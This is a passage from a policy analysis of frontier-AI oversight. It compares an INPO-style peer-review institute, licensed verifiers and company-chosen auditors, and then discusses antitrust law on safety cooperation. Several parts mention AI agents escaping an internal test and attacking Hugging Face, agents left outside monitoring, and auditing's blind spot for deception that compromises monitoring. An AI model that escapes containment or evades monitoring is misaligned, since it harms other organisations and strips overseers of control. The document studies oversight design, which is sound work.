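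Only a public authority should be able to block a release, because competitors could profit from the delay and a company needs someone neutral to hear its appeal. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) would not give CAISI this power. It supports compulsory evaluations of the most capable models before release, once CAISI is able to carry them out. CAISI would recommend precautions, and the developer would decide whether to release the model and would publish its response to the findings. Publicity might deter a company that cares about its reputation, but it would do little to stop one willing to accept the criticism and release a dangerous model anyway.

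### When reviewers find a grave danger

INPO can promise that the NRC will learn of a reportable problem because federal rules specify what a plant must report. An AI institute would have much less American law to rely on. California's definition of a critical safety incident mostly concerns deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks. In its June blueprint, OpenAI asks for federal reporting of incidents "involving deployed models", but the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July were in an internal test. An institute that passed on only what the law required might not have reported the attack.

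Members would therefore have to accept a reporting duty in their contracts, before anyone knew whose failure would first trigger it. The duty could depend on the type of finding:

| What the reviewers find | Who hears about it |
|---|---|
| A weakness that creates no immediate danger, such as slow responses to alerts | The company, in its confidential report |
| A flaw in software that several labs use | The software's maker at once, then the other labs as soon as they can protect themselves |
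| A model ability that may be classified | Government staff with clearances, before any other lab |
| Agents that have escaped, or could do so at any moment | The company immediately; any victims and the government the same day |

In the last case, the company should stop the run and make the report. If it did not do so within a few hours, the institute would report the danger itself. INPO usually goes to the chief executive first and then to the board, which would take too long when agents can break into another company's systems over a weekend. A senior member of the institute's permanent staff should decide whether a danger is serious enough, because the host would be tempted to play it down and its rivals might exaggerate it.

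CAISI is the obvious recipient of reports in the United States, but it can't order a company to do anything. Its parent department also administers most export controls on commercial technology, so a lab might fear that a frank report would lead to restrictions on its sales. A short, precise list of reportable dangers would reduce that fear. So would protection like that in the NRC agreement, so that a company that reported and fixed a violation found by reviewers would fare better than one that hid it.

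### A regulator without enough staff or independence

The NRC can judge INPO's work because it collects plenty of its own evidence. The NRC reported that when its staff checked INPO's accreditation of training in 2023, they had results from more than 500 inspections a year of operators' continuing training. CAISI has no comparable evidence about AI companies and could not quickly hire enough people to gather it.

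CAISI could start by checking a sample of the institute's work. One official could observe a few reviews a year, as NRC staff observe INPO teams, and CAISI could repeat some of the institute's containment tests. If a lab with good reviews later had a serious accident, CAISI could examine what the reviewers had missed. OpenAI proposes faster hiring, competitive pay and temporary government posts for AI specialists. It also proposes letting a developer release its model if CAISI misses a deadline. Under that rule, if budget cuts made CAISI miss deadlines, developers could release models that it had not finished testing.

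Political priorities can change faster than an agency can build expertise. President Biden's October 2023 order required testing and reporting, but Trump revoked it in January 2025, according to Linklaters' *New U.S. AI Executive Order Favors Tech Innovation While Prioritizing Security*. The NRC is also exposed to political pressure. At a roundtable described in Center on Global Energy Policy's *The Importance of an Independent Nuclear Safety Regulator*, one participant thought the NRC's chairman might have to settle an impasse by negotiating with the White House. The other commissioners could still reject the settlement because each has one vote, whereas CAISI has a single director and no commissioners who could outvote him.

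OpenAI wants Congress to make CAISI permanent, which would do more to keep CAISI in existence than to keep it independent. The peer-review institute could protect itself somewhat by writing its reporting duty into members' contracts, so that a new president could not cancel that duty. It could also send serious warnings to UK AISI and the European Commission when a danger crossed borders, but neither could order an American lab to stop a test conducted entirely in the United States.

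### Whether peer review can start first

The need for a regulator is clearest when a member refuses to improve. In December 1984, INPO began reporting serious problems at Philadelphia Electric's Peach Bottom plant, including employees asleep on the job. More than two years of pressure did not fix them, and the NRC ordered the plant to shut down in 1987. INPO then helped force out the company's leaders by condemning their recovery plan. Bill Reilly of the Deepwater Horizon commission wanted a regulator "very strongly" behind any INPO-style body for oil drilling, according to Insurance Journal's *Commission Weighs Self-Governing Body for Oil Drilling Safety* (2010).

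Devanney stresses, however, that no law or executive order created INPO. This shows that an industry can found a review body without waiting for Congress, but not that the body can manage without a regulator, since the NRC was already licensing every reactor in 1979. According to slides from the think tank CSIS, some members challenged INPO's authority during its first five years, and it gained more after a review by senior executives.

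AI labs could start in the same order. A trial among two or three volunteers would not need a regulator, since each could leave if it disliked the terms, and CAISI could observe without any new powers. The arrangement would become fragile if reviewers found a serious weakness that a member refused to fix. The labs therefore need a public authority that can intervene in such a case, and it needs to be in place before the institute starts assuring anyone that its members are safe.

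## Industry-owned review compared with government-licensed verifiers

The main alternative to a peer-review institute is a system of licensed private verifiers. A government could license private organisations to inspect AI labs, rather than doing it itself or leaving it to the labs. It could require each lab to hire one and withdraw the licence of any that did the job badly. A lab could show these organisations secrets it would never show a rival's engineers, but the verifiers would depend for their income on the companies they judge.

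The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic, proposed government-licensed private regulators in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2019) and developed the idea in a second paper in 2023. In their design, government sets the outcomes it wants, and private regulators compete to find good ways of achieving them. A developer must buy the services of a licensed regulator but can choose which one. Government monitors the results and can revoke a regulator's licence.

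Licensing verifiers works best when government can measure their results. If cars certified by one verifier crash more often than others, officials will soon notice. A frontier lab's verifier is supposed to prevent catastrophes, which may be so rare that a careless verifier and a careful one would have the same record for years. Government would then have to judge the verifiers' methods, which requires some of the expertise it had hoped the verifiers would provide.

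### What the laws and bills contain

An early version of California's SB 813 was fairly close to this design. It would have had the state attorney general designate private bodies that could certify AI models and withdraw the certificates. Certified developers would have gained protection against lawsuits. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) calls this protection civil immunity, while a digest in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) describes a weaker protection, a presumption, which a plaintiff could rebut, that the developer had taken reasonable care.

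The law that the governor approved on 9 September 2026 dropped most of this. According to the final text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), a state agency must decide by January 2028 how to designate independent verification organisations and under what conditions to suspend or remove them. Grounds for removal include conflicts of interest, poor records and lapses in cybersecurity. A verifier may take payment from the company it assesses, as long as the fee does not depend on the result. But no developer has to hire one, and in a lawsuit an audit is relevant but not conclusive. A lab therefore has much less reason to volunteer than under the early version.

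AB 1405, approved the same day, covers auditors who check compliance with California law. From January 2029 they must register with the state, which can remove them from the register for misconduct. To register, an auditor mostly has to describe its business and methods, and the state does not endorse it, so registration falls short of a full licence. The independence rules are more substantial. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) shows that auditors may not assess their own work or assign anyone who helped run the audited activity for the company in the previous 12 months. An earlier version also barred auditors from taking a job with the company for 12 months after an audit, but the final law bans them from seeking or accepting one only during the audit.

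Illinois took the opposite approach to California, making audits compulsory without licensing auditors. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), developers with annual revenue above $500 million and a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations must hire an independent auditor every year from January 2028. The developer chooses and pays the auditor, but neither may have a financial interest in the other. The auditor may see everything reasonably necessary, including unredacted documents, though the developer can insist that the auditor read them on the developer's premises and take no notes. The developer must publish the report, with redactions, within 30 days of receiving it. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) puts the maximum penalty at $1 million for a first violation and $3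 million for later ones, amounts a company of that size could easily afford.

The Illinois auditor mainly checks whether the developer follows a safety framework that covers the required subjects. A developer could pass with a modest framework that it follows faithfully.

The federal FRONTIER Act would address that weakness. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, who supports the bill, says licensed verifiers would judge whether a very large developer's framework would adequately reduce catastrophic risk if properly followed. According to BillTrack50's summary, large developers would have annual compliance audits, and only the very large ones would need continuing assessment by a licensed verifier. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) says that under a draft circulated in June, the director of CAISI would have issued the licences.

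The FRONTIER Act comes closest to Hadfield and Clark's design because it combines a duty to hire a verifier with government control of licensing. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records that the House referred the bipartisan bill to committee on 23 July, and Congress had not passed it by early December. Fathom, which campaigns for independent verification, likes the bill because it sets one public standard and lets competing verifiers improve their methods. Fathom's chief executive, Andrew Freedman, wants verifiers to be "accountable for real-world outcomes", but for catastrophic risk there may be few outcomes to judge them by before a catastrophe happens.

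### Auditors that nobody licenses

The White House Accord of 29 September leaves out both the licence and the legal duty. The National Law Review describes a one-page document with four commitments:

1. The company sets up internal controls to monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training as well as after release.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes the problems it finds.
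3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls, monitoring and detection.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees the auditors' reports and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The Accord does not define an independent auditor, prescribe any tests or require the companies to publish the results. Trump called it "morally binding", but it contains no penalties. The Cato Institute reports a suggestion that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) could punish a company that publicly made these promises and broke them. Duball notes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Trump left the FTC out when he listed the agencies that would deal with misuse of AI.

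According to CNA (2026), the companies also agreed on 3 December that by 31 December, when the auditors are due, they would form the internal team and announce how they would put controls in place. They will aim to have the board committee meet to review compliance by 31 January 2027, when the minimum standards are due. The committees may therefore meet before or just as the standards take effect. They could check that a company has an auditor and a set of rules, but could hardly judge the quality of either.

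The Cato Institute sees the freedom to choose an auditor as an advantage, since government licensing has often been slow and restrictive. It has a point about speed, as the signatories should have auditors about a year before Illinois requires any. They may also hire an excellent one, since they are free to choose METR or Apollo Research, which already have evaluators embedded in some of the labs. However, the Accord would also allow them to hire an auditor who had never examined a frontier model.

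### How much an audit can establish

In January 2026, before any of these laws passed, *Frontier AI Auditing* outlined what an audit of an AI company should involve. Its lead author, Miles Brundage, is a former OpenAI policy researcher who now runs the non-profit AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI). Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance. At higher levels, auditors see more, take longer and rely less on what the company tells them.

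| Level | Length | What auditors can see | What they could still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Limited | Weeks to a few months | One AI system, which they can query with its safety filters on or off, and a few internal documents | Gaps between documents and practice; systems the company did not mention | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| 2. Moderate | Months | Several systems and some of their inner workings, samples of training logs, records of incidents and decisions, and staff from several departments | Problems outside the samples; long-running concealment | $1 million or more |
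| 3. High | Years | Every model, process and decision, with continuous monitoring | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself | Perhaps several million dollars a year |
| 4. Very high | Continuous | The same, plus tamper-evident records, hardware checks and unannounced inspections by several separate teams | Completely new methods of evasion | Perhaps several million dollars a year |

Brundage and colleagues recommend the first level for every frontier developer and the second as a near-term goal for the leading developers. They thought the third might become possible in early 2027 and the fourth late that year, if serious investment began soon. The cost estimates are very uncertain, but money is unlikely to be the obstacle, since INPO's members pay an average of about $5 million each a year.

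Under one proposal, the rules on independence would become stricter at each level of audit. At the first level, auditors would disclose conflicts of interest. At the second, they would also disclose the terms on which they were hired and need several sources of income, so that they did not depend on a single client. At the third, someone other than the audited company would have to pay for the audit. Standard contracts would make it harder for companies to shop around for a lenient auditor, and auditors who were refused access without good reason would assume the worst about what they could not examine. A non-profit body would oversee the auditors, and the government would approve its standards. The body would be modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects the firms that audit American listed companies.

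By this measure, none of the current legal arrangements goes very far. California and Illinois let the audited company pay its auditor, which Brundage and colleagues would accept only at the first two levels. Some of the co-authors work for METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which would probably gain work if the plan succeeded, but the co-authors also propose stricter limits on auditors than either state has adopted.

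A peer review is hard to place on this scale because the two-week visit imagined earlier would be shorter than most first-level audits, but the team would interview staff and read agents' records, as second-level auditors do. The team could cover more in that time because some members would already know how such a lab works.

### Where each form is likely to fail

| | Peer-review institute | Licensed verifier | Auditor chosen by the company |
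|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the reviewer | The institute | The developer, from a government list | The developer |
| Who pays | All members, through dues | Usually the developer | The developer |
| Expertise | Engineers who do the same work elsewhere, with permanent staff | Specialist auditors, whom government has vetted | Whatever the developer looks for |
| Access | Wide, except for secrets useful to rivals | Potentially everything, if the law requires it | Negotiated under the Accord; what is reasonably necessary in Illinois |
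| What the public learns | Nothing | At least whether the developer passed, if the law requires it | Nothing under the Accord; a redacted report in Illinois |
| Sanctions | Pressure from other chief executives, then expulsion | The developer can lose its certificate and the verifier its licence | None in the Accord; fines in Illinois |
| Typical failure | Members go easy on one another | Verifiers go easy on clients | The developer picks a weak auditor or a narrow task |

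Verifiers would find it hard to be strict because they would have so few clients. If five developers shared three verifiers, the average verifier would lose 60 percent of its verification business when one client left. Even without taking a bribe, a verifier might become lenient by giving a client the benefit of the doubt on one close question and then on the next.

An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests that this problem is real and can be partly fixed. Industrial plants there chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution, and many auditors falsely reported readings just below the legal limit. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan found in 2013 that auditors who were instead assigned at random, paid from a central fund and spot-checked reported much more truthfully, and that the plants polluted less. Rechecking an AI lab is harder than taking a second reading from a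 chimney, but a licensing agency could assign verifiers and pay them from a common fund without knowing much about AI.

The threat of withdrawing a licence may also be weaker than it looks. If the government removed one of three verifiers, the other two might not have the staff to take over its clients. Officials who needed every developer to have a verifier would be tempted to let a bad one keep its licence.

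Peer reviewers have a different reason to be lenient. A Google engineer writing a harsh report on OpenAI would know that OpenAI's engineers would review Google next. Both companies could learn, without making a deal, that mild reports are followed by mild reports. Economists call this mutual forbearance. It would be easiest to sustain in a group of three, where each company would soon be reviewing its own reviewers. A larger membership would make it harder to sustain, as would a permanent staff that wrote the reports and set the grades.

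### One weakness under each form

Suppose a lab uses thousands of AI agents internally to write code and run experiments. It monitors its released products well, but one research group never connected its agents to the monitoring system, and nobody outside the group knows. The lab promises in its published safety framework to monitor internal use "where appropriate".

A peer-review team would have a good chance of finding the gap. It would compare the list of current runs with the list of monitored ones, and an engineer on the team who had set up similar monitoring would know which groups tend to be left out. The team would record an area for improvement, tell the chief executive but not the public, and check the fix on its next visit. If the lab decided that monitoring the group was too expensive, the institute could lower its grade and press its executives but could not force it to comply.

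In Illinois, the framework must cover risks from internal use, including models that get around oversight, so the auditor would have reason to look. But a promise to monitor "where appropriate" gives the auditor little to enforce. The lab could argue that it had judged monitoring inappropriate for this group, and the auditor might well conclude that it had substantially complied. If the lab had promised to monitor every agent, the auditor would have to report the same gap as a deviation, and the state could seek a fine. The law thus gives a lab some reason to promise less. The lab must also send the state regular summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, but these could not include a gap it had not noticed.

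A verifier under the FRONTIER Act would judge whether the framework was adequate, so it could object to the phrase "where appropriate." That objection might make the lab commit to monitoring every agent, but the verifier would find the unconnected group only if it also compared the framework with practice.

The Accord covers this gap, since the companies promised to watch for models that access technical systems in unintended ways. Whether an audit found the gap would depend on what the lab hired the auditor to examine. An auditor hired to examine the monitoring of a flagship product could truthfully report that it worked. Brundage and colleagues use the term "portfolio blindness" for this error, in which an auditor correctly assesses one system but reaches the wrong conclusion about the company. A broader audit might find the gap and report it to the board committee, which could order a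 repair. If the committee did nothing, nobody outside the company would have to be told.

### Peer review that advises, verifiers that certify

The two forms of review have different weaknesses, so a lab could undergo both. Peer reviewers would visit first and advise the lab in confidence. Some months later, a licensed verifier would run its own tests and state publicly whether the lab met a legal minimum. In the example, the peers would find the unconnected group and the lab would have time to connect it. If the lab did not, the verifier could refuse the certificate, and a regulator could act on the refusal.

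Peer review and licensed verification would also check each other. If verifiers kept finding serious faults at labs that had just received good grades from their peers, the peer reviewers were probably grading too leniently. If a verifier certified labs where peer reviewers kept finding serious faults, the institute could warn the licensing agency about that verifier without revealing the details of any review.

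The difficult question is whether the verifier should read the peers' report. Reading it would save time, but employees would soon realise that what they told a visiting engineer could lead to the company losing its certificate. The verifier could instead learn only that a review had taken place and whether the lab had met its deadlines for repairs. The lab would still have to disclose anything that broke the law, and could receive credit for finding it, as utilities do when an INPO evaluation uncovers a violation.

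The institute should not choose, pay or license the verifiers, or the labs would control both the peer review and the verification. SAFA's plan to set qualifications for auditors comes close to this. Its founders know what an auditor must be able to do, so their advice would be useful, but a public authority should set the qualifications.

Running both an industry institute and licensed verifiers would cost more and draw on the same small pool of experts, but existing laws give the two a way to share what they learn. Illinois asks developers to explain how they incorporate "industry-consensus best practices" into their frameworks, so the institute's criteria could become part of what auditors check. In California, the working groups that help write the criteria for verifiers must include engineers from competing AI companies as well as safety experts. Illinois's audits and California's criteria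 are not due until January 2028, although Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum told MLex (2026) that 2027 would be "the year of the AI audit". Peer reviewers could use 2027 to find out which checks reveal real weaknesses. The labs would be tempted to recommend checks they already pass, so the safety experts in California's working groups would need to see the evidence for each one.

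## What antitrust law allows

A peer-review institute would be made up of competing labs, unlike a licensed verifier, which sells a service to the labs it checks. American courts are much more suspicious of agreements among competitors than of contracts between a company and its suppliers. They would have some reason to be suspicious here, because if engineers from Google and Anthropic gave OpenAI a low grade and OpenAI then postponed a model, Google and Anthropic, its two closest rivals, would profit from the delay.

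### Agreements condemned outright and agreements judged by their effects

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits contracts, combinations and conspiracies in restraint of trade. Almost any contract restrains somebody, so the Supreme Court reads the section as covering only unreasonable restraints. A court can infer an agreement from what companies say and do, even if nothing is in writing. Section 1 does not cover decisions a company makes alone, so the training pauses that OpenAI and Anthropic each chose in 2026 raised no issue under it.

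Courts condemn a few kinds of agreement outright, or "per se", including agreements to fix prices, rig bids, divide up customers or produce less. A plaintiff has to prove only that competitors made the agreement, and the competitors cannot defend it by pointing to good effects. Courts judge most other agreements by the "rule of reason". They ask how much market power the companies have, how the agreement harms competition, what benefits it brings, and whether the companies could have achieved those benefits in a less restrictive way.

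The Justice Department can prosecute the worst violations as crimes. Injured competitors and customers can also sue for three times their losses. A lawsuit by an excluded start-up could therefore threaten the institute as much as a federal prosecution.

The labs could not defend their agreement in an antitrust case simply by showing that it made the public safer. In the 1970s the National Society of Professional Engineers barred its members from competing on price for a job, arguing that cheap engineering leads to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court rejected this defence in 1978, holding that companies may not justify an agreement by arguing that competition itself is harmful, and that anyone who believes this should take the argument to Congress.

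Safety still counts in an agreement's favor when it makes a product better. If one lab's warning helps two others contain their AI agents, all three have better products to sell and still compete with each other. An agreement is harder to defend when it produces safety by reducing competition.

### Two cases about safety standards

*American Society of Mechanical Engineers v. Hydrolevel* (1982), the first of two leading cases on standards bodies, involved a company that used its position in a safety organisation against a new competitor. The society publishes a boiler code that most states had written into law. McDonnell & Miller dominated the market for a device that shuts off a boiler when its water runs low, and Hydrolevel had begun selling a rival device with a time delay. A McDonnell & Miller vice-president was also vice-chairman of the committee that interpreted the relevant part of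 the code. He and his colleagues drafted an inquiry to the society with the committee's chairman, who then wrote the reply. The reply implied that a device with a time delay was unsafe, and McDonnell & Miller's salesmen showed it to customers. The Supreme Court held the society liable because the officials had acted with its apparent authority, even though the society had not approved the scheme or gained from it.

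*Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988) concerned steel producers who blocked a change to a private safety code without breaking the rules of the association that wrote it. The National Fire Protection Association was about to let builders use plastic conduit, the piping that protects electrical wires, as an alternative to steel. The producers recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against the proposal at its annual meeting, where it lost by 394 votes to 390. They argued that this was lobbying, which the law protects, because many governments adopt the association's code. The Supreme Court rejected this argument but accepted that private safety standards can help buyers if they rest on "the merits of objective expert judgments" and if the procedure keeps members with a commercial interest from biasing them.

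Based on these cases, an institute should publish draft criteria, invite comments from developers outside the membership and record the evidence for each decision. Nobody should interpret a criterion in a dispute that affects their own employer, and a second group should check every official interpretation. No single commercial interest should have enough votes to decide an outcome. A lab that objects to a finding should be able to appeal to someone who does not work for a competitor.

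SAFA's founders would find it hard to provide the last two safeguards on their own, because they are one another's closest rivals and all three sell access to models whose weights they keep private. They would need independent members with real votes, and probably some from companies that publish their weights.

### The institute's acts, from safest to riskiest

No court appears to have ruled on a body like the proposed institute, so the order in this table is an inference from cases about other industries.

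| Act | Risk | Main reason | What would lower the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing incident reports | Low | Technical warnings help each lab protect itself and need not reveal its business plans | Removing release dates, training plans and customers' names |
| Writing criteria | Fairly low | Common criteria can improve safety, but the founders might favour their own methods | Describing outcomes and letting labs reach them in different ways |
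| Giving confidential ratings | Moderate | Reviewers see rivals' unreleased work, and members could treat grades as hints about when to slow down | Having permanent staff set the grades and screen what members learn |
| Publishing ratings | Moderate to high | A low grade could send a lab's customers to the companies that helped to grade it | Publishing the method, hearing appeals and leaving customers free to choose |
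| Denying membership or services to a lab that fails | High | The lab might be unable to compete | Letting a public authority decide |
| Agreeing to delay training or release | Highest | Competitors would be restricting what they make | Obtaining authority from Congress |

An article on the legal site Mondaq puts incident reports, model vulnerabilities and defensive techniques among the subjects most like the cybersecurity warnings companies already share. It places capabilities, release timing, investment in training and the pace of innovation closer to what antitrust law prohibits. A single report can contain both kinds of information. To explain the Hugging Face attack to other labs, OpenAI had to describe how its agents escaped, but it did not have to disclose when it would release the model involved.

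More specific criteria carry more antitrust risk. *The “Safety” Cartel* (aicentral) points out that a company that helps set a safety threshold has some influence over whether a competitor's model clears it. If the institute required every developer to be able to withdraw a model after release, OpenAI could comply, but Mistral could not recall weights that people had already downloaded. The requirement might be a sensible precaution, but it would also eliminate a form of competition that the founders would prefer not to face, so a court would want to see evidence for the requirement.

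INPO tells every member's chief executive how each plant scored. An AI institute could do the same, as long as it didn't include details of unreleased models with the grades. The restrictions that protect a host's secrets during a visit would also help show a court that the visit was about safety.

Publishing a poor grade carries limited antitrust risk as long as nobody has to act on the grade. In 1980 the American Academy of Ophthalmology called a new type of eye surgery experimental, and several surgeons who performed it sued. A federal appeals court ruled against them in 1989 because the academy had not stopped anyone from offering the surgery or patients from choosing it. The institute would lose much of this protection if its members also agreed not to do business with a low-graded lab.

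In *Radiant Burners v. Peoples Gas* (1961), a trade association refused its seal of approval to a new gas burner, allegedly under the influence of competing manufacturers, and utilities in the association then refused to supply gas for it. The Supreme Court allowed the burner's maker to proceed with its suit. If cloud companies refused computing power to any lab outside the institute, the lab could make much the same complaint.

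Expulsion alone is not always illegal. In 1985 the Supreme Court declined to treat a buying group's expulsion of an office-supplies shop as automatically illegal. It reserved that treatment for groups with market power or exclusive control of something a company needs to compete. A purely advisory institute could therefore expel a lab at modest legal risk. The risk would be much greater if developers needed membership to obtain compulsory insurance, the strongest of the inducements considered earlier. Federal law exempts much of the insurance business from antitrust rules when states regulate it, but the exemption does not cover boycotts. An institute that punishes holdouts more severely therefore has a greater need for a statute that protects it.

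### Agreements on pace

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argues that companies must increase their models' capabilities more slowly. According to Holland & Knight, Amodei suggested that labs could agree that a model with a certain dangerous ability must pass specified alignment checks before they develop it further. They could also agree to limits on the computing power they use for training, the design of training runs or the use of AI to build better AI.

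A court could see any of these as an agreement to produce less and condemn it outright. The labs could reply that they would still be selling their existing models, and judges are often reluctant to condemn an unfamiliar kind of arrangement outright. In 1984, for example, the Supreme Court applied the rule of reason to college football's limits on television broadcasts, because college sport cannot exist without some common rules. But it found those limits illegal anyway, and AI models can plainly exist without an agreement to develop them slowly. Even under the rule of reason, the labs would be defending less competition on the ground that competition is dangerous, an argument the Court rejected when the engineers made it in 1978.

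In 1969 the Justice Department accused the large American carmakers of using a joint research programme on pollution controls to delay the controls. The companies settled without a trial. Unlike the carmakers, who allegedly held back a safety improvement, the AI labs would be holding back capabilities to gain time for safety research. But the case shows why an enforcer might look closely at rivals who say they are cooperating for the public's benefit.

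Holland & Knight suggests that companies invest jointly in safety research while each sets its own timetable. A peer-review institute can do the same. Its reviewers may tell a lab that its test environment is unsafe, and the lab may choose to postpone a run to repair it. But if the other members have promised to wait until the repair is finished, they have agreed on pace instead of each setting its own.

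Minimum testing periods are harder to classify. A rule that every lab must test a model for 30 days resembles an ordinary quality standard, but it also fixes part of the release schedule. The institute would face less legal risk if it required each lab to show that its tests were adequate, however long they took.

### The protection available

The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) have had no general guidelines on cooperation among competitors since the Biden administration withdrew the previous ones in December 2024. According to Mondaq's *DOJ And FTC Seek Public Input For Guidance On Business Collaborations*, under those guidelines the agencies would not challenge a collaboration covering 20 percent or less of the market. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic together would almost certainly have exceeded that share, though a larger share did not make a collaboration illegal.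 The agencies asked for comments on a replacement in February 2026, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026) described them as still working on it in July.

Companies can instead ask the agencies about a particular plan. The Justice Department can issue a business-review letter stating whether it currently intends to challenge the plan, and the FTC can issue an advisory opinion. In 2000 the Justice Department said it did not intend to challenge a plan by the Electric Power Research Institute to exchange cybersecurity information among energy companies. A similar letter would suit an AI institute because the labs could describe exactly what reviewers would see and who would set the grades. But the letter would cover only what they described, and the department could change its mind. The letter also would not stop a state or a competitor from suing, although a judge might find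 it persuasive.

The Justice Department and the FTC also issued a joint statement in 2014 saying that properly designed exchanges of technical cyber-threat information were unlikely to cause antitrust problems. Congress went further in the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which exempts private companies from antitrust liability when they exchange threat indicators and defensive measures for cybersecurity purposes. The exemption lasts only as long as Congress keeps renewing the law. It could cover a warning about a software flaw that AI agents had exploited, but would be less likely to cover a report that night staff were afraid to stop a test.

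The National Cooperative Research and Production Act, which Congress passed in 1984 and extended in 1993, covers joint research, including testing and the exchange of research information. It requires courts to apply the rule of reason to that research. If the participants notify the Justice Department and the FTC within 90 days of their agreement, a successful plaintiff can recover only actual damages, not triple damages. The labs could develop containment tests together under the Act. But the Act generally excludes agreements that restrict a participant's other research, so it would not protect a promise to train more slowly.

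In 2004 Congress gave similar protection to organisations that develop standards. The protection covers writing and interpreting a voluntary standard and using it to assess whether someone complies, which is close to what a review team does. To qualify, an organisation must be open, balance the interests of those involved, give them due process, decide by consensus and hear appeals. A board made up entirely of members' chief executives, like INPO's, might not meet this test. The 2004 law also protects only the organisation, not the companies that take part in it, so a member such as Google could still face triple damages for misusing a committee.

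Only Congress can grant complete immunity, and courts interpret it narrowly. In 1963, for example, the Supreme Court let a securities dealer sue the New York Stock Exchange, a self-regulatory organization, which had made its members cut off his direct telephone connections without a hearing. No regulator had the power to review that decision. In later cases, the Court protected conduct that the SEC actively supervised. A FINRA for AI might get similar protection, but only for decisions that its supervisor actually controlled.

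Section 708 of the Defense Production Act already offers another route. It lets the president sponsor a voluntary agreement among companies to meet a national-defence need, and gives participants who follow the agreement a defence against antitrust claims. The attorney general must first find that a less anticompetitive agreement would not achieve the purpose. The government used this power in 2020 to coordinate medical supplies during the pandemic. Using it to slow AI development would stretch the law's purpose, because Congress mainly wanted to help companies produce more.

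Informal approval from the White House would not exempt AI developers from antitrust law. In 1940 oil companies told the Supreme Court that federal officials had known of and encouraged their efforts to support petrol prices. The Court held that this gave them no immunity. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) reports that the companies behind the White House Accord agreed to meet regularly and establish safety standards. President Trump's support for those meetings would not protect the companies if they agreed on release dates.

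The institute would also have to follow European law, since the leading labs sell their models there. Article 101 of the EU's main treaty prohibits agreements that restrict competition, with an exception when the benefits are large enough, consumers share in them and the restriction is indispensable. Mayer Brown's *Antitrust At Scale* (2026) notes, in a discussion of pricing software, that European enforcers need not prove a formal agreement, because an exchange of information can be enough. The European Commission's guidelines are fairly lenient toward voluntary standards that anyone can help write. The Commission is much stricter about agreements to limit innovation. In 2021 it fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond what the law required.

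### The waiver dispute of 2026

In a footnote to his September essay, Amodei suggested that some coordination on pace would need "government mediation or waivers of antitrust restrictions". Miller (2026) reports in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that Altman, Musk and Hassabis endorsed versions of the proposal within hours.

FTC chair Andrew Ferguson responded three days after the essay appeared. "Regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging," he said, according to Mondaq. He suspected the large labs of wanting protection from new competitors, which is as much a political objection as a legal one.

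Two Democratic appointees also opposed an exemption. Lina Khan, Ferguson's predecessor as FTC chair, said that existing laws deal with dangerous and defective products and contain no exception for AI. Jonathan Kanter, who ran the Justice Department's antitrust division under President Biden, said genuine collaboration on safety needs no exemption "because the antitrust laws don't prohibit that kind of work".

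Stanley Woodward, the Justice Department official who oversees antitrust, was more open to discussion. *US Weighs Antitrust Guidance on AI Safety, Top DOJ Official Says* (Nylen, 2026) reports that on 17 September Woodward was considering whether to update the cybersecurity guidance to cover AI. He offered to meet with any frontier lab and said none had asked. The labs apparently became more active afterwards. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies had approached both Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown.

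The two sides were partly arguing about different things. Kanter defended the legality of safety and security work, which covers most of what a peer-review institute would do. Amodei wanted permission for limits on the pace of development, which Kanter's answer does not make lawful. The labs also have a fair point about private lawsuits, because supportive statements from officials do not stop a competitor from suing for triple damages.

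In November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) published answers from unnamed antitrust experts on whether competing labs need protection to slow down together. Most opposed an exemption, and the most common view was that guidance would help. One thought a standards organisation could work within current law. Another warned that industries have often used safety to justify anticompetitive standards. A contributor who preferred guidance cited the engineers' case and objected to letting officials trade competition for safety at all. At least one would accept an exemption or guidance for explicit coordination.

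By early December neither agency appeared to have issued the guidance these experts wanted. Amodei had meanwhile put more weight on legislation, and *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes principles for a law on AI. If Congress set a speed limit, each lab would be obeying the law and would not need an agreement with its rivals.

### Which functions need a new law

Under existing law, the institute could share incident reports, write criteria, visit labs and grade them confidentially. It should ask for a business-review letter before the first visit. It should also adopt the open procedures that the 2004 Act requires, even if its board does not qualify for the Act's protection. It could later publish the grades if labs could appeal them and customers remained free to ignore them.

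The institute would need a statute, or a public authority making the decision, before it could keep a failing lab from getting insurance, computing power or market access. A common limit on training or release would need either a law imposing it or an exemption with close government supervision. The institute should therefore keep discussions of the pace of development out of its meetings. A promise to slow down together could expose its members to lawsuits over the whole programme, including reviews that would have been lawful on their own.

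## Evidence from other industries' self-regulatory clubs

Without a new statute, a peer-review institute could inspect AI labs, grade them confidentially and embarrass their executives, but it could do little about a lab that ignored it. Several industries have tried to improve safety or cut pollution through clubs with similarly limited powers. The best-studied is Responsible Care, the American chemical industry's programme, and its results are much less encouraging than INPO's reputation.

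### Responsible Care without inspectors

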